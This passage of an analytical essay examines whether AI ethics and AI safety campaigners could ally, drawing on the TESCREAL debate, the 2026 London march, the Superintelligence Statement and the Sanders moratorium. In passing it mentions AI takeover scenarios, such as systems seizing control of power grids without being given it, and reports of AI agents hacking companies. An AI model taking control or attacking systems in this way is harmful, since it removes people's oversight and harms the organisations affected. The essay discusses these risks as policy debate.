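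The coin metaphor also fails to separate executives who warn about AI while building it from campaigners who want governments to stop the next training run. Bender's description fits the executives quite well but not the campaigners, because nobody campaigns to stop what they think is inevitable. The critics tend to merge the two groups. *AI 2027* is a scenario with two endings, one of which is human extinction. Hanna told KQED that its lead author works at OpenAI, but he had left the company in 2024. Eye magazine quotes a passage of the book which says that people who fear for humanity's future should be working to cut carbon emissions, and complains that there is instead "a mad dash towards ever-larger models". The 2023 pause letter was an attempt to halt that dash. The Gradient is more careful, and grants that many people who worry about extinction criticise the laboratories and their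 devotion to products.

Part of the objection still holds. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* argues that the safety camp inspired the founding of OpenAI and other leading labs by spreading the belief that superintelligence was achievable and supremely powerful. If so, the warnings have already worked as advertising once, whatever the people who gave them intended. An ethics researcher could reasonably ask safety allies to stop repeating the companies' unproven claims about their products and to keep those companies out of drafting any joint bill.

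The Gradient also offers some common ground, perhaps unintentionally. The essay points out that in every story in which AI kills everyone, people have first given it important decisions, or control of things like power grids and computing resources. The ethics camp has studied for years what happens when institutions such as courts and hospitals hand decisions to software. Safety researchers would answer that a capable enough system might take control without being given it, but they don't want people to give AI that control either.

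### The argument from shared roots

In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the safety camp to a family of older movements. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. A reply in Asterisk, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, explains the less familiar ones. Transhumanists want technology to give people new senses and indefinitely long lives. Extropians and cosmists want to settle space and create minds unlike ours. Singularitarians expect people to build a superhuman intelligence fairly soon, and rationalists belong to a community that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. According to Häggström, who opposes them, Gebru and Torres spend many pages linking this family to eugenics, racism and Christian ideas about the end of the world.

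Torres argued in a February 2024 podcast that nobody should trust the safety advocates who now call for a slowdown, a conclusion Häggström also reports. In Torres's view, these advocates have the same roots as the accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI as fast as they can with little regulation, and are therefore the same kind of people. Torres said they will join the race to superintelligence once they believe that alignment is solved. Torres does not want anyone to win that race, even safely, and regards superintelligence as an inherently Western and colonial project.

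Coming from these movements is weak evidence for this prediction, because by Torres's own account they produced both people who are racing to build superintelligence and people who are trying to stop them. People's stated goals and past actions are better evidence.

Torres has a stronger case on both counts than the genealogy suggests. Many safety researchers say openly that they want very capable AI once somebody knows how to control it. Häggström writes of the "enormous benefits" of getting safety right. He also admits that talk of slowing AI was close to taboo in his camp, because people were afraid of looking like Luddites, until writers such as Grace began discussing it openly in 2022. A partner who joined the cause so recently, and whose support is conditional, might well leave.

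Members of a temporary alliance do not need to share a long-term goal. A tenant who hopes to buy her flat and a neighbour who wants the city to own the building can both fight the landlord's plan to demolish it, then disagree about ownership once the building is safe. If safety campaigners left after ten years because they thought alignment was solved, the ethics camp would still have gained ten years of slower development and any laws the two camps had won together.

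The danger, as in any bargain between the camps, is that the safety camp gets its law first and then leaves the alliance. An ethics group can protect itself by insisting that both camps' measures go into the same bill, or that its own pass first. It should also ask who will decide that alignment is solved. The worst case for the alliance is probably that a laboratory announces it has solved alignment and half of the safety camp believes it. An agreement that only outside examiners can lift the limit would make that less likely.

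### Which two against the third?

Torres groups safety with accelerationism against ethics, and Häggström replies by going through the other ways to split the three groups. Ethicists and accelerationists have also taken the same side. At a public debate in June 2023, Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun argued that AI does not threaten humanity's existence, against Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Max Tegmark. Häggström counts Mitchell, who is not the Margaret Mitchell of *Stochastic Parrots*, as an ethicist. LeCun was then Meta's chief AI scientist and a leading accelerationist.

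Häggström prefers to see ethics and safety as natural allies against accelerationism, because both want society to take the risks of AI seriously and proceed with caution, while accelerationists play down all of those risks. He used to find Torres's pairing of safety with accelerationism absurd, but now concedes that there are signs in its favour, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic give "at least lip service" to safety and race ahead anyway.

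Many ethics researchers do agree with LeCun that extinction is not a realistic danger. But they agree with the safety camp that governments should restrain the companies, and an alliance to slow AI needs only that agreement. Still, Häggström makes an alliance sound easier than it is when he places everyone on a line from caution to speed, because the *Stochastic Parrots* authors had already refused to be placed on it.

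He also found that calls for the other camp to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethics side, though he had expected them from both. Safety researchers he knew hardly ever objected to work on bias, only to the demand that they stop talking about extinction. As an example, he cites Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, who called replacement by smarter machines a more serious threat than discrimination but added that discrimination needs urgent attention. Häggström complains that Gebru and Torres quoted the comparison but cut the part about urgency.

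Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's later count of hostile papers supports his view. The safety side is not always so patient outside the journals. After the extinction statement of May 2023, one of its supporters suggested on a forum that it was time to hit back, and wondered about suing people who call safety researchers eugenicists for defamation. The safety camp already has access to prime ministers, so it has less need to ask anyone else to keep quiet.

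Häggström weakens his appeal when he speculates about why ethicists dismiss the risk of extinction. He suggests that many see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, and so have trouble with a danger that would kill everyone. He labels this as speculation, but it has the same fault as the argument from shared roots, because it explains where an opponent's opinion came from without rebutting it.

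His advice to his own camp is more useful. He still believes the longtermist case for preventing extinction, but thinks safety advocates should stop leading with it in public. Talk of generations thousands of years away makes the danger sound less urgent, when the claim is that AI may kill people alive today, within years. Ethics researchers who distrust longtermism could consider that claim without first accepting the philosophy. This change would not win over Bender and Hanna, who want to discard the talk of doom altogether, so an alliance hoping to include them would have to leave extinction out of its joint statements.

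## What happened when the camps acted together?

On 28 February 2026 about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. Campaigners against AI's present harms and campaigners against the risk of human extinction from AI had planned the march together. Such joint organising is rare. More often, people from both camps back the same measure separately or happen to hold similar views. Neither requires compromise, so both are weaker evidence that an alliance could last.

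### The London march

The main organisers of the march were PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug. PauseAI, founded in 2023, belongs to the safety camp and campaigns for an international pause in frontier AI development. Pull the Plug, then only a few months old, campaigns mainly on the harm existing products do. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, Pull the Plug's founders were Frieda Lurken, who had helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor. Neither came from AI ethics research, so their willingness to march with PauseAI does not show that Gebru or Bender would do the same. Smaller partners included Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies, and Mad Youth Organise.

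PauseAI (2026) put attendance at more than 300. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion in a church afterwards. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) reported "thousands", but another text from the same organisation, which Salleh (2026) reposted in *for concern of biocultural regionalists*, gives nearly 300. Even 300 was a large increase on earlier protests. PauseAI UK's first, in 2023, had two participants, as its director Joseph Miller told Foot (2026) in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, and a protest in summer 2025 drew a few dozen.

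The two groups made different demands. PauseAI wanted the head of every AI company to support a "pause in principle", a promise to stop if all the others stopped too and independent auditors checked compliance with an international treaty. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he thought he would support this, so PauseAI concentrated on OpenAI and Anthropic. In *March Against The Machines* (2026), Pull the Plug called on the British government to fund citizens' assemblies and carry out their decisions. In these assemblies, ordinary people hear from experts and decide how the country should use AI.

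Either demand could succeed without the other. A citizens' assembly might restrict facial recognition but not the training of larger models, and the company heads could all endorse a pause without giving the public any say. After the march, the coalition put both demands into one statement, published in MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026). This was closer to a bargain than an incompletely theorized agreement, because each group put its supporters behind the other's demand.

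PauseAI UK deliberately kept its identity separate, with its own sign-up page that listed only its own demand. The page was headed "March Against the Machines" when it had 24 sign-ups, but by 92 sign-ups PauseAI was calling the event an "AI Safety March". Its supporters carried placards in the group's orange and black. PauseAI could therefore write about extinction without Pull the Plug having to do the same, and neither group had to approve the other's wording.

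The separation was harder to keep up in the street, where everyone heard the same speeches. PauseAI's leaders talked about existential risk and autonomous weapons. Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Outside Meta's office, the crowd shouted "no" when a host asked whether they trusted the technology companies with their jobs, data and children. Transformer's reporter met picture-book makers angry that companies had scraped their work, and a computer scientist whose main worry was being turned into paperclips by an AI, as in Bostrom's thought experiment.

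### What the marchers made of it

The organisers were pleased with the march. Miller (2026), in *One year of PauseAI UK*, calls it a great success in building a coalition between "historically opposed" interests. Lurken told Transformer that both sides had good points and that the two sets of concerns "don't have to be played out against each other".

Phil Hazelden, a programmer who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, was much less happy. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* quotes him calling most of the speeches "frankly dumb" and the mood "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing". Hazelden is optimistic about AI apart from the danger of extinction, and he did not want his presence to count as support for causes he rejects. One speaker, for example, complained about nuclear reactors powering new data centres, which Hazelden saw no reason to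 oppose. He believes groups with deep disagreements should be able to ally on particular points, but he did not feel the other side was cooperating with him.

The discussion in the church shows what he meant. Three of the six people at his table were mainly worried about extinction, but when someone summarised their conversation for the room, extinction was only the first in a long list of concerns. People at another table said the only thing they could all agree on was a right to hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp.

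Other safety campaigners who had marched largely accepted this description but were more positive about the event. One replied that the march was for the general public, journalists and politicians, not for people who already read about superintelligence, and that it had drawn a larger crowd with little loss of clarity. Another had started a chant about everyone dying if anyone builds superintelligence, and thought that alone had made the march worth attending. PauseAI UK members later argued at length about whether chants should mock "techbros". Hazelden thought he might attend another PauseAI protest, but probably not one held jointly with a group he disliked.

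They also disagreed about how many of the 300 had come for a pause. Miller wrote that the two groups were present in equal numbers. A reader concluded that PauseAI's turnout was about 150 and that Miller should not count the whole crowd as growth in support for a pause. Miller answered that 150 was probably too low, because many people had come for both groups and PauseAI had received more sign-ups. One marcher guessed that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one. If so, only about 75 people came for a pause, roughly what the same reader estimated for the previous summer's protest. The march was bigger than its predecessors, but the safety camp's share of the increase depends on which guess is right.

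### The fear of a diluted message

Some in the safety camp had expected this trouble. In a forum debate before the march, one participant argued that the measures that would help are drastic, such as forbidding private individuals to own more than eight of the processors used for AI, and negotiating an international pause with China. The participant argued that governments will consider such measures only if the people involved have a fairly accurate picture of the danger, which is that the laboratories are trying to build something more capable than any human being and nobody has a reliable way to control what it would want. Audiences tend to imagine a better chatbot instead. On this view, talking about present harms unconnected to the control problem may attract supporters, but the loss of understanding outweighs that benefit.

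This argument goes beyond the objection that different fears produce different laws. Even if both camps wanted the same drastic law, a crowd that did not understand the reason for it might be unable to get it passed. But the argument's author acknowledged that recruiting people with other worries would make more sense if a useful and politically feasible bill already existed and only needed a bigger coalition.

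Others in the debate feared a conflationary alliance, in which members unite behind a word or slogan that they understand differently. Such an alliance can grow quickly because nobody has to settle what the word means. But when somebody acts on the slogan, members can discover they have been supporting something they did not want.

At the London march, the two camps may have used the same words to mean different things. Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI Global, told the crowd that they had all "arrived at the same conclusion: slow down". Yet Pull the Plug's official demand was about who makes decisions about AI, not how fast companies develop it. Pull the Plug's *About Us* says the group is neither against technology nor "anti-AI", and that it wants to pull the plug on "Big Tech's undemocratic control". A person afraid of extinction could shout "pull the plug" and mean the machines. A volunteer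 writing for Extinction Rebellion UK agreed that the marchers wanted a pause, but compared it to "a collective intake of breath", while PauseAI means an audited halt under an international treaty.

Miller argues that PauseAI cannot easily weaken its main demand because the demand is in its name. He also thinks worry about lost jobs or killer robots can be a "stepping stone" to worry about extinction, because those dangers are easier to picture and are already becoming real. PauseAI places all these dangers on one scale, which society moves along as AI grows more powerful.

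American campaigners make a similar case in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that explains extinction risk to the public, says the movement must "take side roads to get to the destination". Alex McCoy, an organiser on the left, warns that Congress will respond to whichever organised groups turn up, and that the safety camp will be left out if it stays away from ordinary politics. The commentator Anton Leicht, by contrast, fears that a movement that tries to address everyone's concerns may stop focusing on extinction and lose the expert credibility that has been the safety camp's main asset.

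The stepping-stone argument is more convincing for some worries than for others. Someone who fears losing a job to AI has to think about what future systems will be able to do, and may go on to ask who will control them. An illustrator who objects to scraping is complaining about something that has already happened, and payment could settle it. To test the argument, somebody would have to ask marchers like these a year later whether they now supported a global pause.

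A narrower protest also did fairly well without a coalition. On 21 March 2026, about 200 people joined Stop the AI Race in San Francisco, where earlier protests of this kind had drawn about 25. The lead organiser, Michaël Trazzi, told Understanding AI that he had chosen a demand that staff and managers at the companies might accept, rather than trying to hold the largest possible protest against AI. He wanted each company to agree to pause if everyone else did, and he aimed the demand at Anthropic's employees in particular. Some speakers discussed chatbots that encourage teenagers to kill themselves, but most people the reporter spoke to had come because they were worried about human extinction.

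### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The institute's reasons for concern included the loss of livelihoods, civil liberties and dignity as well as extinction, so people with different worries had grounds to sign. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump who belongs to neither camp. Signing took less cooperation than organising a march, because the signatories had to support only this one measure and did not have to campaign together or agree on anything else.

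The statement divided the safety camp itself. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the one-sentence warning about extinction alongside people who wanted to stop them. Max Tegmark offered the new statement to the head of every leading American laboratory, and none signed. Some of its supporters saw this split as a benefit because it broke up a conflationary alliance, in which "AI safety" had covered both people who want nobody to build superintelligence for now and people who think it inevitable and want a careful company to build it first.

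An OpenAI researcher declined to sign, objecting that superintelligence has no agreed definition and fearing that a ban would drive development into secrecy. Tegmark replied that lawyers could work out definitions once there was the political will for a ban. Another critic who declined accepted the condition about safety but not the one about public support, since many good policies were unpopular at first. Tegmark also reported that an employee of a leading company would have signed but feared for their career.

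Ethics researchers looking for safety allies can also use the split to distinguish between campaigners who want to stop AI and executives who only warn about it. Both groups had signed the 2023 warning, but they divided as soon as a statement included a ban.

### The data-centre moratorium

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. Sanders had met Eliezer Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares the month before. In making his case, he cited the economy, privacy and democracy, as well as "our very survival as human beings". The bill's design suits a coalition because people who oppose a data centre near their homes would get an immediate reprieve, while safety campaigners, unions and child-protection groups would gain leverage over the law that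 ended the pause.

Speakers at the San Francisco protest had already celebrated Sanders's support. But Brian Merchant, a journalist who covers labour and technology, told Understanding AI that Sanders's warnings about survival were "alienating among certain people on the labor left", his usual allies, many of whom think AI companies exaggerate how fast the technology is improving. The two sides also compete in elections. In a North Carolina primary, a fundraising group led by the safety advocate Brad Carson backed Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat the candidate Sanders had endorsed.

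Understanding AI doubts that local opponents of data centres will become a lasting part of such a coalition. Their most common complaint is about water, which many safety advocates consider greatly exaggerated, and they may lose interest once they have stopped the project near them. More than 25 projects, worth over $50 billion, were cancelled in 2025 after local opposition. But after one developer withdrew from Matthews, North Carolina, it proposed a similar project a hundred miles away, and OpenAI is building a huge centre in the United Arab Emirates. A national ban would stop developers from moving a project elsewhere in the country, but not from building abroad.

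Some on the left also opposed a moratorium. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* calls it "a massive strategic blunder for the Left" and argues that it would probably increase the concentration of wealth it is supposed to stop. This could happen if firms that already own data centres kept them while newcomers could not build any. The article calls for democratic oversight of AI instead, which is close to what Pull the Plug demanded in London.

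Neither the federal bill nor its best-known state counterpart has become law. Both chambers of Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. The federal bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. If they do, their supporters will still have to agree on what "comprehensive AI legislation" must contain.

### The autumn of 2026

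In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call. The London marchers had asked for something similar in February, but they wanted a pause. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei opposed a general pause. He proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

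The executives and PauseAI had reached partly similar views without forming an alliance. Ethics researchers who regard such warnings as hype had no obvious reason to join either. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December. Critics close to the ethics camp had said much the same about OpenAI's lobbying. They made that criticism because they wanted stricter rules than the companies would write for themselves, so it does not make them allies of Sacks.

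Meanwhile, fear of extinction was drawing people in by itself. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days in September, after news of AI agents hacking companies and a widely reported warning of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. Signing up is much easier than marching, and the hacking stories were about events that had already happened. Still, the surge counts against the view that the safety camp can grow only by talking about issues other than extinction. In October, protesters across the United States demanded a freeze on AI development, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026).

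By the end of the year the two London groups were holding large events of their own. PauseAI's rally on 21 November drew about 1,000 people, more than three times as many as the joint march, as Mills (2026) notes in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*. On 5 December, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led hundreds of people from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. They reused the name "March Against the Machines" from February, but Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* mentions neither PauseAI nor extinction. It lists surveillance, misinformation, copyright theft and environmental damage, and invites people to march in a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. Some marchers carried placards reading "Stop AI before it stops us".
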